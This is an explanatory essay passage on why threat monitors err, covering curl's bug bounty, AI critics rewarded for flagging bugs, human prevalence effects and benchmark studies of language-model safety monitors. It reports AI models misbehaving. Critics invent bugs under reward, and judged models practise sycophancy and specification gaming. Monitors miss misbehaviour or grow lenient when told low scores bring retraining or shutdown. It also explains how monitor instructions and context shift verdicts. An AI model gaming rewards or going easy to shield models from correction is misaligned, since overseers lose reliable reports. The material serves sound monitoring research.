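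Bounties like this pay for valid reports and charge nothing for invalid ones, but the work of writing a report used to act as a penalty. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000. If preparing one takes $500 worth of work, submitting it makes sense only when the chance of success exceeds 50%. If an AI tool cuts the work to $4, that threshold falls to 0.4%. Takáts had warned of the same effect in banking, where technology that makes reports cheaper can lead banks to cry wolf even if fines stay the same.

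In an official notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project blamed its bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". According to LWN, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, also complained that every report arrived labelled critical. If those labels were meant to attract attention or money, they were threat inflation in the strict sense, because they misstated severity.

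Stenberg had first tried other deterrents. Reporters had to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He also banned users, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked better, though not well enough.

Some of the bad reports may have been sincere. Stenberg also pointed to marketing that persuades people their AI tools work, and someone who trusts a poor tool may believe a false report. AI tools also helped people find real bugs. mjtsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes an article saying that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Because the bounty and the new tools both contributed, we can't tell from this episode how many bad reports the tools would have produced without the money.

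In May 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic was offering open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, as part of Project Glasswing. Developers who run a bug-finder on their own code have to read its false alarms themselves, which gives them a reason to keep false alarms rare that outside bounty hunters don't have.

### Critics that invent bugs

AI developers have trained models called critics to find faults in other models' work. An early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then compared several critiques of the code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether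 it omitted any serious problem and whether it included invented bugs or nitpicks.

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and also more likely to include a spurious one. Across models, too, those that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT write several critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

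quality score + w × number of passages criticised

The quality score came from a second model that OpenAI had trained to predict the contractors' ratings. The weight w rewards each complaint, valid or not. Raising it made the critiques more complete but also produced more spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues said they did not know which balance between completeness and spurious claims would be best for training ChatGPT.

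Without this search, CriticGPT was more conservative than ordinary ChatGPT. Its claims were more often right, but it could miss more bugs. Training a critic by reinforcement learning (adjusting a model to earn more reward) therefore doesn't automatically make it accuse more. CriticGPT's reward came from people OpenAI had told to prefer accurate, concise critiques, so inventing bugs could lower its reward. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT caught more bugs and made fewer false claims, which changing the threshold alone could not achieve.

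Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks.

Repeated reviews can also make a critic less selective. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a model reads the same work several times, and a single complaint is enough to flag it. If each reading falsely flagged 5% of sound work, and the errors were independent, ten readings would flag about 40% of it.

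The clearest evidence that rewards can produce false accusations comes from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*. They gave two small code models short Python programs, half of which contained a bug. A model could answer "correct" and earn b points whether or not the program had a bug. Or it could answer "buggy" and give an input meant to make the program fail, which earned r points if the program did fail on it and nothing otherwise.

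Let p be the share of a model's examples that worked on buggy programs before this training. It was a little over 70% for both models. A model that called a buggy program buggy received an average reward of pr, and the ratio pr/b measures how strongly the reward favored accusations. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model called correct.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
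| Before training | 80% | 74% |
| After training at pr/b = 2 | 79% | 78% |
| After training at pr/b = 3 | 45% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, a successful accusation earned about four times as much reward as a verdict of "correct". The two models came to flag 93% and 87% of the buggy programs, but also about half of the correct ones. If only one program in 100 had a bug, fewer than 2% of either model's accusations would be right.

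A false accusation always earned nothing, while calling a correct program "correct" always earned b. But a model that could not tell the programs apart would earn pr/2 on average by accusing all of them and b by accusing none, so it should accuse all of them once pr/b exceeds 2. The real models could partly tell them apart, but Bottman and Oblomkov explain that rewarding "buggy" on buggy programs made the models more inclined to say it about every program. From measurements taken before the training, they predicted that false accusations would start to increase at a pr/b of about 2.15 to 2.2.

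In another run, one model was trained only on buggy programs, at a ratio of just 1.25. Within 30 training steps, it called none of the correct programs correct. Developers who train a monitor mainly on examples of misconduct could face the same problem. However, this result comes from a single run, as does every table entry for a trained model.

Other developers have designed rewards that discourage unfounded claims. *RLAC* (2025) describes a critic that proposes a fault and learns from an external check of whether the fault is real. The critic in *ExecuCritic* (2026) also learns from the results of running programs. Its developers saw no reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly) and thought that learning from these results was a plausible reason. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the critic flagged correct code as faulty.

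None of these experiments rewarded a model for judging an AI agent's motives. No test can confirm that an agent meant to deceive in the way that running a program can confirm a bug. A monitor rewarded for convincing reviewers might learn to give persuasive accounts of hostile intent. This is an inference from the code experiments, and it needs to be tested separately on models fine-tuned to detect misbehaviour.

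### Rewards for staying quiet

Operators can also have reasons to make a monitor flag too few threats. Users complain about false alarms and reviewers have to read them, while a missed threat may go unnoticed or harm somebody else. Suppose a monitor gets no points for catching a threat and loses 1 point for each false alarm and 10 for each discovered miss. If people discover only one miss in 100, the monitor loses an average of 0.1 points per miss. To maximize its score, it should flag a case only when the chance of a threat exceeds 1/1.1, or about 91%.

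Takáts notes that banks, too, are naturally reluctant to report their own clients, and in his model a bank that faces only small fines stops checking transfers altogether. If the additional reports that Gara and colleagues found after inspections were useful, Italian banks had probably been withholding some suspicions worth reporting.

Bottman and Oblomkov's code models also reported too few bugs when the reward for accusations was too low. At a ratio of 0.95, calling a buggy program correct earned slightly more reward than trying to find its bug, and both models ended up identifying at most 3% of the buggy programs.

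A model that raises no alarm may still have the information it needs to raise one. Bottman and Oblomkov ran similar experiments with logic puzzles, in which the model had to say whether a statement followed from given rules. Some models learned to answer "yes" almost every time because the reward did not check that answer. The researchers then tested these models with a simple classifier they had fitted to the original model's internal activity. In 92% to 99% of pairs, the classifier still ranked a puzzle whose correct answer was "yes" above one whose correct answer was "no", so the models still distinguished the two internally. Bottman and Oblomkov did not run this test on the code models that accused too often.

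Starting with generous rewards and reducing them later led to fewer false "yes" answers. A model that had first trained with rewards only for proven answers got at least 67% of the "no" puzzles right in all three runs, at a payoff that made the original puzzle model answer "yes" to most of them. By then it was better at producing valid proofs, so honest answers earned more.

Penalising both kinds of error equally can also train a monitor to flag nothing when threats are rare. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trained a model to judge whether a coding agent's work would pass its tests, with 1 point for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This reward favours whichever verdict is more likely to be right, which is reasonable when success and failure are both common. But in the million-action example, a monitor that never flagged anything made fewer errors than the useful one, so it would also get a higher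 reward.

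## Do standards of threat shift when threats become rare?

People's standards can shift because the thing they are looking for has become rarer, even when their rewards stay the same. In some psychology experiments people began to count milder cases, and in others they missed more of the real ones. Rarity alone should not shift the standard of an AI monitor that scores each case separately, but that standard can drift if operators give the monitor a quota, retrain it on its own flags or show it other cases alongside the one it is scoring.

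### Dots, faces and research proposals

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% after trial 350. The first group judged each colour much the same at the end as at the start. The second group became more likely to call the in-between dots blue.

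As examples of a concept become rarer, people expand the concept to include cases they had previously excluded. Researchers call this prevalence-induced concept change.

The effect also appeared with more complex concepts. In one experiment, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to judge milder faces as threatening. In another, 84 students acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would make them itch but was described as a remedy for itching. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

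Students still expanded their idea of blue when they knew that blue dots would become less common, when researchers asked them to judge the same colour the same way each time, and when that request came with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students. The bonus may have helped a little. In the statistical model for that experiment, the coefficient for the difference from the stable group was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with both. A sudden drop in blue dots had about the same effect as a gradual one, and when blue dots became more common, students' idea of blue shrank.

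Levari and colleagues show the size of the shift as curves, not as a percentage. In a pilot of a similar experiment, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*) found that the colour people were equally likely to call blue or not blue shifted by 0.6 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect.

The experiments show that standards changed, but they don't show that the later answers were wrong, because there is no correct answer to whether a face looks threatening. Still, a face does not become more dangerous when other dangerous faces disappear. If "threat" comes to cover milder cases but readers still understand it in the old sense, they will think the reported threats are more severe than they are.

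### Rare targets that people miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had found what looks like the opposite in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). When people search images for a target that is rarely there, they miss a larger share of the targets that do appear, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) that making a target rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

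Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, and this threshold shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include.

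Some of this caution is sensible, because a rare target needs stronger evidence to be probable. But a threshold that minimises the number of errors is too high when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in Ling and Sheng's airport example.

A higher threshold may not explain all the misses. People may also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, although *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes this for searches of moving displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to wandering attention.

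The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including making people respond more slowly and search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and those also increased false alarms.

### Why the effects differ

Levari and colleagues gave participants no feedback, while participants in many search experiments learn after every trial whether their answer was correct.

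Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by having people judge purple and blue dots twice, once with feedback and once without. Each time, they reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. As blue dots became rarer, the 51 people analysed called the same dots blue less often with feedback and more often without it. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had feedback first did not expand the category afterwards.

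Their explanation is that people try to behave consistently but have different information. Without feedback, someone who answers "blue" less and less often may suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. With feedback, they see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because most dots are not blue, so they become stricter.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found a similar pattern when people searched for a letter T among Ls. When targets were rare, people who received feedback missed a larger share of them. Without feedback, people raised more false alarms, but their miss rate did not reliably change.

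Evidence for prevalence-induced concept change is weaker in more realistic tasks. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that rarity made people stricter when they had feedback. Without feedback they became slightly more lenient, but the change was not statistically significant. Caruso and colleagues describe similar results for people identifying cancerous blood cells and spotting road hazards. Without feedback, the strictness disappeared, but people did not reliably become more lenient. The low-prevalence effect is therefore better established in practical tasks than prevalence-induced concept change.

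Feedback is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the tasks differ. A person can overlook a knife in a crowded X-ray image but can hardly overlook a single dot in the middle of a screen.

### A model of the shift

Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes range-frequency theory as a leading explanation for the expanding concept. According to the theory, people judge a case partly by its position between the mildest and most extreme cases they have seen, and partly by its rank among all those cases.

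Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, cases are spread evenly within each half of the scale, and people give position and rank equal weight. At first, half the cases score above 50. A case at 50 is halfway up the range and more severe than half the other cases, so its judged severity is

(0.50 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.50

If only 6% of cases now score above 50, the same case is still halfway up the range but more severe than 94% of the others:

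(0.50 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.72

A case now needs a severity of only about 35 to be judged 0.50. Someone who reports everything above 0.50 will therefore start reporting cases with severities between about 35 and 50, without having decided to change the standard.

Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 experiment by Levari that supports range-frequency theory. When the rare category also came to include more extreme examples, so that the ambiguous cases kept the same relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared. But *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) replicated the colour effect twice and found that range-frequency theory and a rival model, in which people keep adjusting their threshold, could both predict its size and timing.

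### Quotas and rankings

A classifier that scores each case separately and flags those above a fixed threshold does not shift its standard when threats become rare, because it gives the same case the same score whatever else it has processed. Its precision still falls, as Bayes' rule implies, because false positives make up a larger share of the cases it flags.

A quota changes this. Suppose a monitor processes 10,000 cases a day and must send the 100 with the highest scores to reviewers. For simplicity, assume it ranks every real threat above every harmless case. Now suppose real threats fall from 80 a day to 5. The last row shows the result if the operators had instead kept the threshold at the lowest score sent on the first day.

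| | Real threats | Cases sent | Harmless cases sent | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100, before | 80 | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.20% |
| Top 100, after | 5 | 100 | 95 | 5% | 0.95% |
| Fixed threshold, after | 5 | 25 | 20 | 20% | 0.20% |

Rarity alone would have reduced precision from 80% to 20%. The quota reduced it further, to 5%, by filling the 75 vacant places with harmless cases that the monitor would previously have ignored. If harmless cases' scores follow a bell curve, the lowest score sent falls from 2.9 to 2.3 standard deviations above their average. If threats instead became more common, reaching 300 a day, the quota would leave 200 of them unreported.

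Sending reviewers 100 cases may still be worthwhile if they have time, particularly if the ranking is imperfect. It becomes threat inflation if the cases carry a label, such as "high risk", that no longer means what it used to. Percentile scores have the same problem, because one case in 100 is always in the top 1%. An instruction to pick the most suspicious of 25 actions has it too, because all of them may be harmless.

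The reviewers' own standards may shift as well. Their queue has gone from mostly real threats to almost all harmless cases, and if they seldom learn how a case turned out, they are in much the same position as the students judging dots. If they came to count 20 of the 95 harmless cases as threats, they would report 25 threats a day instead of 5, and a 94% fall in real threats would look like a 69% fall. Levari and colleagues warn that organisations may fail to notice their own success for this reason. Reviewers who get prompt feedback may instead miss some of the five real threats.

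### Retraining on flags

Retraining a monitor on its own flags does not necessarily make it stricter or more lenient. If the threshold is fixed and the new version learns to copy the old one's decisions exactly, it will be just as strict and make the same mistakes.

Combining retraining with a quota can make a temporary shift permanent. Suppose threats have fallen to 5 a day, and developers label each day's top 100 cases as threats, train a new version to reproduce those labels, and then drop the quota. The new version has learned to flag 0.95% of harmless cases, so if threats return to 80 a day, it will flag about 174 cases where the original sent 100. Labeling cases by what investigators found, instead of by what the monitor flagged, would avoid this.

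Training on accurate labels can make a model miss threats when they are rare, which is the opposite of what Levari's students did. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network that processes cases in order, first on 500 balanced examples and then on 500 in which only about 10% came from the upper half of the scale. On a test with a similar imbalance, the network missed 39% of the rarer category and almost none of the common one. This matches Ling and Sheng's observation about ordinary classifiers trained on very few threats. Albrecht and Spektor's network was tiny, so the result is weak evidence of how a large language model would behave.

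### Language models that see other cases

A language model's standard of threat can shift without retraining if its prompt includes other cases. Operators often put many cases in one prompt to save money.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, asked five fairly small language models to judge the harmfulness of 2,000 social media comments, in batches of 25. Putting the same comments into different random batches changed 13% to 16% of the decisions, while trivial changes such as rewording the instructions altered at most 6.5%. Larger models were affected too, though generally less. Most of the difference came from the order of the comments and each comment's place in the batch, but the other comments in the batch also mattered.

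Batching could also shift the overall threshold for flagging comments. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments when it judged them one at a time and 31% when it judged them in batches, though its ranking was slightly more accurate in batches. A developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the change. But Xie and Alanwar formed the batches at random and did not make harmful comments rarer, so their experiment does not test prevalence-induced concept change.

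*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) varied the mix of earlier verdicts in a conversation. Twelve models judged computer code, online comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. A model's most common verdict after earlier questions differed from its verdict in a new conversation in 15.3% of comparisons, and in 29% of those about code. Verdicts shifted most on cases where the model was already uncertain, and five earlier answers had about as much effect as 50. However, the study is poor evidence about which way verdicts shifted, because its reported scores, under its own definition, contradict its description of the direction.

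The closest evidence on prevalence comes from *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026), in which language models chose relevant studies for five research reviews. The share of candidate studies that were relevant differed between reviews, and the effect of batching varied with that share. Telling the models the share had little influence and did not clearly improve their performance. This resembles the finding that students ignored a warning about blue dots.

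None of these experiments made threats rarer partway through a sequence and then checked whether the model began to flag milder cases. The claim that language-model monitors do this is therefore an inference from human experiments and from evidence that context changes models' verdicts. Operators can avoid the risk by having the model judge each case in a new conversation, as Temkit recommends. Xie and Alanwar recommend this too, and add that storing the shared instructions for reuse recovers most of the extra cost.

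## Do language-model monitors flag harmless AI behaviour?

A language model that judges each case in a new conversation can still flag harmless behaviour, and in tests many models often do. But the rate depends heavily on the model, its instructions and the kind of behaviour it is judging. For example, one small model trained on insecure code flagged 3% of harmless programs but 39% of harmless answers to questions. Many monitors also miss a lot of harmful behaviour, and some make both errors often.

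### What the monitor sees and returns

The monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* received a task and another model's response. Yang and colleagues told each monitor to act as a "rigorous safety auditor" and presented the other model as a student. The monitor answered only true or false under the basic instructions, but under the longer ones it also had to name each kind of misbehaviour, rate its severity and quote the passages that showed it.

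*PreAct-Bench* has a monitor give an agent's plan a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The instructions suggest treating the score as the probability that the plan contains something unethical, but they also define 50 as having no idea. These instructions are consistent only if half of all plans are unethical. If only 8% were, for example, a monitor with no idea about a particular plan should answer 8, and answering 50 would overstate the probability about six times.

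### Results for 22 models

*AutoMonitor-Bench* pairs each of its 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same request, which gives 3,010 samples in three categories. Safety and permission violations include insecure code and harmful answers. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer because the prompt suggests a wrong one. Specification gaming means appearing to complete a task while violating its purpose, such as inventing references when told that nobody will check them.

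Across the 22 models, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and false alarm rates varied about as widely. Two Llama 3.1 models raised the most false alarms, while GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast raised very few. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), but differences in miss rates account for only about 29% of the variation in false alarm rates. Much of the rest probably reflects skill. Grok-4-Fast and GLM-4.7 did comparatively well on both measures, and many models did worse than others on both.

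Yang and colleagues mainly tested models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens. Today's strongest models may do better, but operators who need to check every action often choose cheap monitors.

### Why asking for evidence raised false alarms

Asking for quoted evidence increased false alarms for most models, especially for safety violations. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, misses in that category fell from 6% to 1%, but false alarms rose from 40% to 66%. The next table covers all three categories for the four models with detailed results. The d′ values, calculated from the published error rates, measure how well each model distinguished misbehaviour from harmless responses.

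| Model | Basic: misses | Basic: false alarms | Basic: d′ | Evidence: misses | Evidence: false alarms | Evidence: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 0.8 | 25% | 50% | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 1.2 | 13% | 53% | 1.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 36% | 1.4 | 7% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 0.8 | 20% | 36% | 1.2 |

For the first three models, d′ fell slightly, so the longer instructions mostly lowered the threshold for flagging. Qwen3-14B, by contrast, made fewer errors of both kinds. When the models were shown a few labelled examples, GPT-4o-mini missed half as much but raised more false alarms, while DeepSeek-V3 missed slightly more and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

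Yang and colleagues suggest that monitors asked for evidence read too much into text that is easy to quote. For example, a harmless reply to a question about explosives may contain words as alarming as those in a harmful reply. Sycophancy tends to be spread through a response, which may be why asking for quotes helped less with it.

Under the longer instructions, monitors also had to look for features that "could degrade safety or reliability", which covers more than misbehaviour. They had to give the verdict before the quotes, so the quotes cannot have influenced the verdict of a model that doesn't reason before answering. The request for categories, severities and quotes may itself have implied that there was something to find.

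Some of the "false" alarms may have been justified. Many pairs in the safety category come from a dataset in which people chose the better of two replies to a harmful request. Yang and colleagues labelled the chosen reply harmless, but the better of two replies can still be harmful. The specification-gaming labels depend on the judgement of two PhD students trained in psychology and data science, although the tasks included programming and responding to security incidents.

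### Training a monitor on misbehaviour

Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to recognise misbehaviour. They used 153,581 examples, either all together or one kind at a time, none of which involved specification gaming. Each table cell gives the miss rate followed by the false alarm rate, in per cent. "Working" means the model's written reasoning.

| Training data | Insecure code | Harmful answers | Sycophancy: questions | Sycophancy: reasoning problems | Gaming: code | Gaming: questions |
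|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 29 | 17 / 51 | 54 / 5 | 62 / 6 | 49 / 35 | 33 / 11 |
| Insecure code | 0 / 3 | 27 / 39 | 57 / 2 | 69 / 0 | 86 / 6 | 47 / 0 |
| Harmful answers | 51 / 24 | 13 / 16 | 63 / 2 | 70 / 4 | 60 / 11 | 29 / 3 |
| Sycophancy: questions | 21 / 67 | 2 / 93 | 5 / 66 | 2 / 85 | 7 / 89 | 1 / 64 |
| Sycophancy: reasoning, no working | 61 / 31 | 19 / 59 | 14 / 12 | 4 / 4 | 41 / 27 | 28 / 14 |
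| Sycophancy: reasoning, with working | 40 / 47 | 15 / 82 | 14 / 52 | 11 / 61 | 29 / 79 | 8 / 69 |
| Everything | 0 / 2 | 12 / 17 | 17 / 16 | 17 / 25 | 70 / 7 | 35 / 2 |

Training the model on insecure code cut its misses on insecure code from 59% to 0% and its false alarms from 29% to 3%. No change of threshold could have lowered both. But the trained model missed 86% of specification gaming in code, up from 49%.

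A monitor trained on sycophantic answers to questions flagged 98% of harmful answers but also 93% of harmless ones. Even on the kind of answers it had trained on, its false alarm rate was 66%. Training on sycophantic solutions without the working gave error rates of only 4% on similar problems and changed most other results much less, so sycophancy as a subject wasn't the cause.

Training data with too much misbehaviour could produce a monitor that flags harmless behaviour. This may have happened when Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model only on buggy programs. Yang and colleagues did not require the training examples to come in pairs, but they did not test this explanation.

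They repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B. After training on insecure code, the model again missed almost no insecure code, with 3% false alarms, but it missed 90% of gaming in code. The sycophancy results were less consistent. Training on questions led to false alarm rates from 18% to 79%, with the lowest on the kind of sycophancy used in training. Training on solutions without the working had succeeded with the smaller model, but the larger one missed 64% of similar cases. Every run used the same random seed, so some results may be flukes. Still, the results from both models suggest that a monitor trained on one kind of misbehaviour can be precise about that kind and unreliable about others.

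### Models that resist a bad hint

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). The researchers gave six open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics, with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In others, it appeared in metadata or in code for checking answers. Ideally, a monitor would flag a model if it switched to the hinted answer but not if it kept its own.

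The researchers defined a monitor's over-sensitivity as

share of all responses flagged × share of responses that kept their original answer

With Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the monitor, average over-sensitivity ranged from 31% on the smallest model's responses to 59% on the largest model's. The corresponding measure for missed misbehaviour stayed below 4%.

Over-sensitivity is not a false alarm rate, because its formula assumes that flags are unrelated to whether a model kept its answer. Suppose models switch to the hinted answer in 20% of cases and keep their own in the rest. A perfect monitor would flag exactly that 20%, yet its over-sensitivity would be 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. The score also rises automatically when models keep more of their answers, which may partly explain why more accurate models seemed to trigger more false alarms.

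Even so, a score of 59% implies many false alarms. If the model kept 80% of its answers, the monitor must have flagged about 73% of all responses. Even if it flagged every response with a changed answer, it must also have flagged two-thirds of those with an unchanged answer. Other assumptions about how many answers the model kept give a minimum of about 59%.

The monitors' explanations show how some of these errors arose. In one case, the metadata gave the answer as C. The model kept its answer of B, writing that its own analysis pointed to B and that the metadata might be wrong, but the monitor flagged it for relying on the metadata. In another case, GPT-4o-mini penalised a model for ignoring the hint, because the model's answer conflicted with the planted answer key.

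Yang, Wu and colleagues gave candidate monitors the same instructions and found that GPT-4o-mini was the most prone to false alarms and GPT-5-nano the most prone to misses. They used the two models' contrasting reports to train a more balanced monitor, which got the best score for six of the eight kinds of hint. But that score combines the two flawed measures. If 20% of answers switched, a monitor that never flagged anything would score 89 out of 100, while a perfect monitor would score only 84.

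### Correct code that models reject

Programs offer a firmer test because running them can show whether they work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether programs met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

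| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |

With the longest instructions, GPT-4o caught four more faulty programs than with the shortest, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. That could be worthwhile if a bug might cause a disaster, but in ordinary programming it would waste a lot of time. Here too GPT-4o gave its verdict first, so the request for a fix seems to have made it more likely to reject programs even before it wrote an explanation. Two models rejected slightly fewer correct programs when they had to explain their verdicts, which suggests that asking for explanations doesn't always lead to more false rejections.

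Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that language models gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half cited a supposed logic error, often without an example that would make the program fail. Another 14% relied on an invented requirement, 13% on a supposed mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" instead of "at most"), and 12% on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Unlike the trained critics that invented bugs, these models had not been specially rewarded for finding fault.

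A few objections may be fair, because a short requirement can leave unusual cases unspecified. But labelling errors can't explain the effect of the instructions, since Jin and Chen used the same programs each time.

### Suspicious and neutral instructions

Monitors often receive other opinions about a case alongside the evidence, such as a flag from a cheaper monitor or a comment from a person. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested how much such opinions affect a model's verdict. Four models judged whether AI agents had completed their tasks, and could inspect files, query databases or run code to check. The researchers then added a note from a supposed domain expert who was confident of the opposite verdict. In the worst case, the false note overturned 40% of the verdicts that a model had got right without it.

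In one example, an agent had to move a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but still failed the agent because the expert's note said it had left something undone. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the model similarly found the right answer and then deferred to the note. Their longer investigations ended in reversals more often than their shorter ones.

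False reports of failure did more damage than false reports of success on four of the five datasets. Wording also mattered in tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reported many more faults when told that one was present than when asked to check for one. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and an expert's opinion had more effect than another language model's. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. Neutral instructions should therefore ask whether something happened without suggesting that it did.

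Brown and colleagues studied success at a task rather than misconduct, but a monitor that receives cases marked "suspicious" is in a similar position. Hiding the mark may not be right, because an earlier flag is evidence if the first monitor is reasonably accurate. Adding a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut the share of correct verdicts overturned by notes from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts corrected by notes from 30% to 12%.

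Instructions can also make models more lenient. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had three models judge the same 1,520 responses with and without a sentence about the consequences of the scores. Without that sentence, the models called 9% to 14% of safe, helpful answers on one safety benchmark unsafe, but at most about 1% of refusals. They usually flagged fewer responses when told that low scores would lead to retraining or shutdown. They also usually flagged fewer when told that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users, although that might have been a reason for greater care. The largest shift was in DeepSeek-R1, whose rate of flagging subtly harmful answers fell from 33% to 23%. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so reading a monitor's reasoning may not reveal this kind of influence.

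### From benchmarks to daily use

Half the samples in *AutoMonitor-Bench* are misbehaviour. Under the basic instructions, Gemini-2.5-Flash detected 85% of the misbehaviour and flagged 36% of the harmless responses, so about 70% of its flags were correct. If only one sample in 1,000 were misbehaviour and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 420 would be correct.

The false alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary work, though, because many of the benchmark's harmless responses answer a harmful request or resist a planted temptation, and most ordinary work contains neither. Anthropic's classifier, which does a different job, flagged only 0.4% of real actions. A benchmark can therefore overstate both the false alarm rate, by using unusually difficult harmless cases, and precision, by including too many threats.

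*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from three dedicated safety monitors for agents, in four combinations of monitor and dataset. Of these alarms, 239 (47%) concerned safe behaviour, ranging from 39% to 58% across the combinations. Among the 27 alarms the monitors scored as least dangerous, 12 (44%) were false. Since these were no more likely to be false than the rest, raising the threshold would have removed real and false alarms in similar proportions. A low threshold alone therefore cannot explain the false alarms, because the monitors also couldn't distinguish well among the cases they flagged.

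Whether a language-model monitor is biased towards false alarms or misses depends on the model and the kind of behaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* has equal numbers of harmful and harmless samples. Under the basic instructions, all four models with detailed results missed more sycophancy than they falsely flagged. For specification gaming, all four had more false alarms than misses, and DeepSeek-V3 missed 10% of the harmful samples while flagging 65% of the harmless ones. For safety violations, GPT-4o-mini had more misses and the other three had more false alarms. The experiments with evidence, notes and training show that developers can change a monitor's bias, sometimes by accident.

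Missed alerts are a particular problem when an agent wrongly reports that it has finished a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language models were poor at catching these false reports. With the same number of human reviews, simple classifiers based on word frequencies caught four to eight times as many as the best language-model judge.

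## Do safety classifiers treat harmless users as dangerous?

AI companies also screen what people ask chatbots, and their classifiers sometimes block a student's chemistry question or a programmer's debugging request. Published block rates range from about one query in 2,000 to almost every question about biology. Much of the difference comes from how much harmless material developers chose to block, so a blocked question doesn't necessarily mean the classifier misjudged the danger.

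### How a classifier learns what to block

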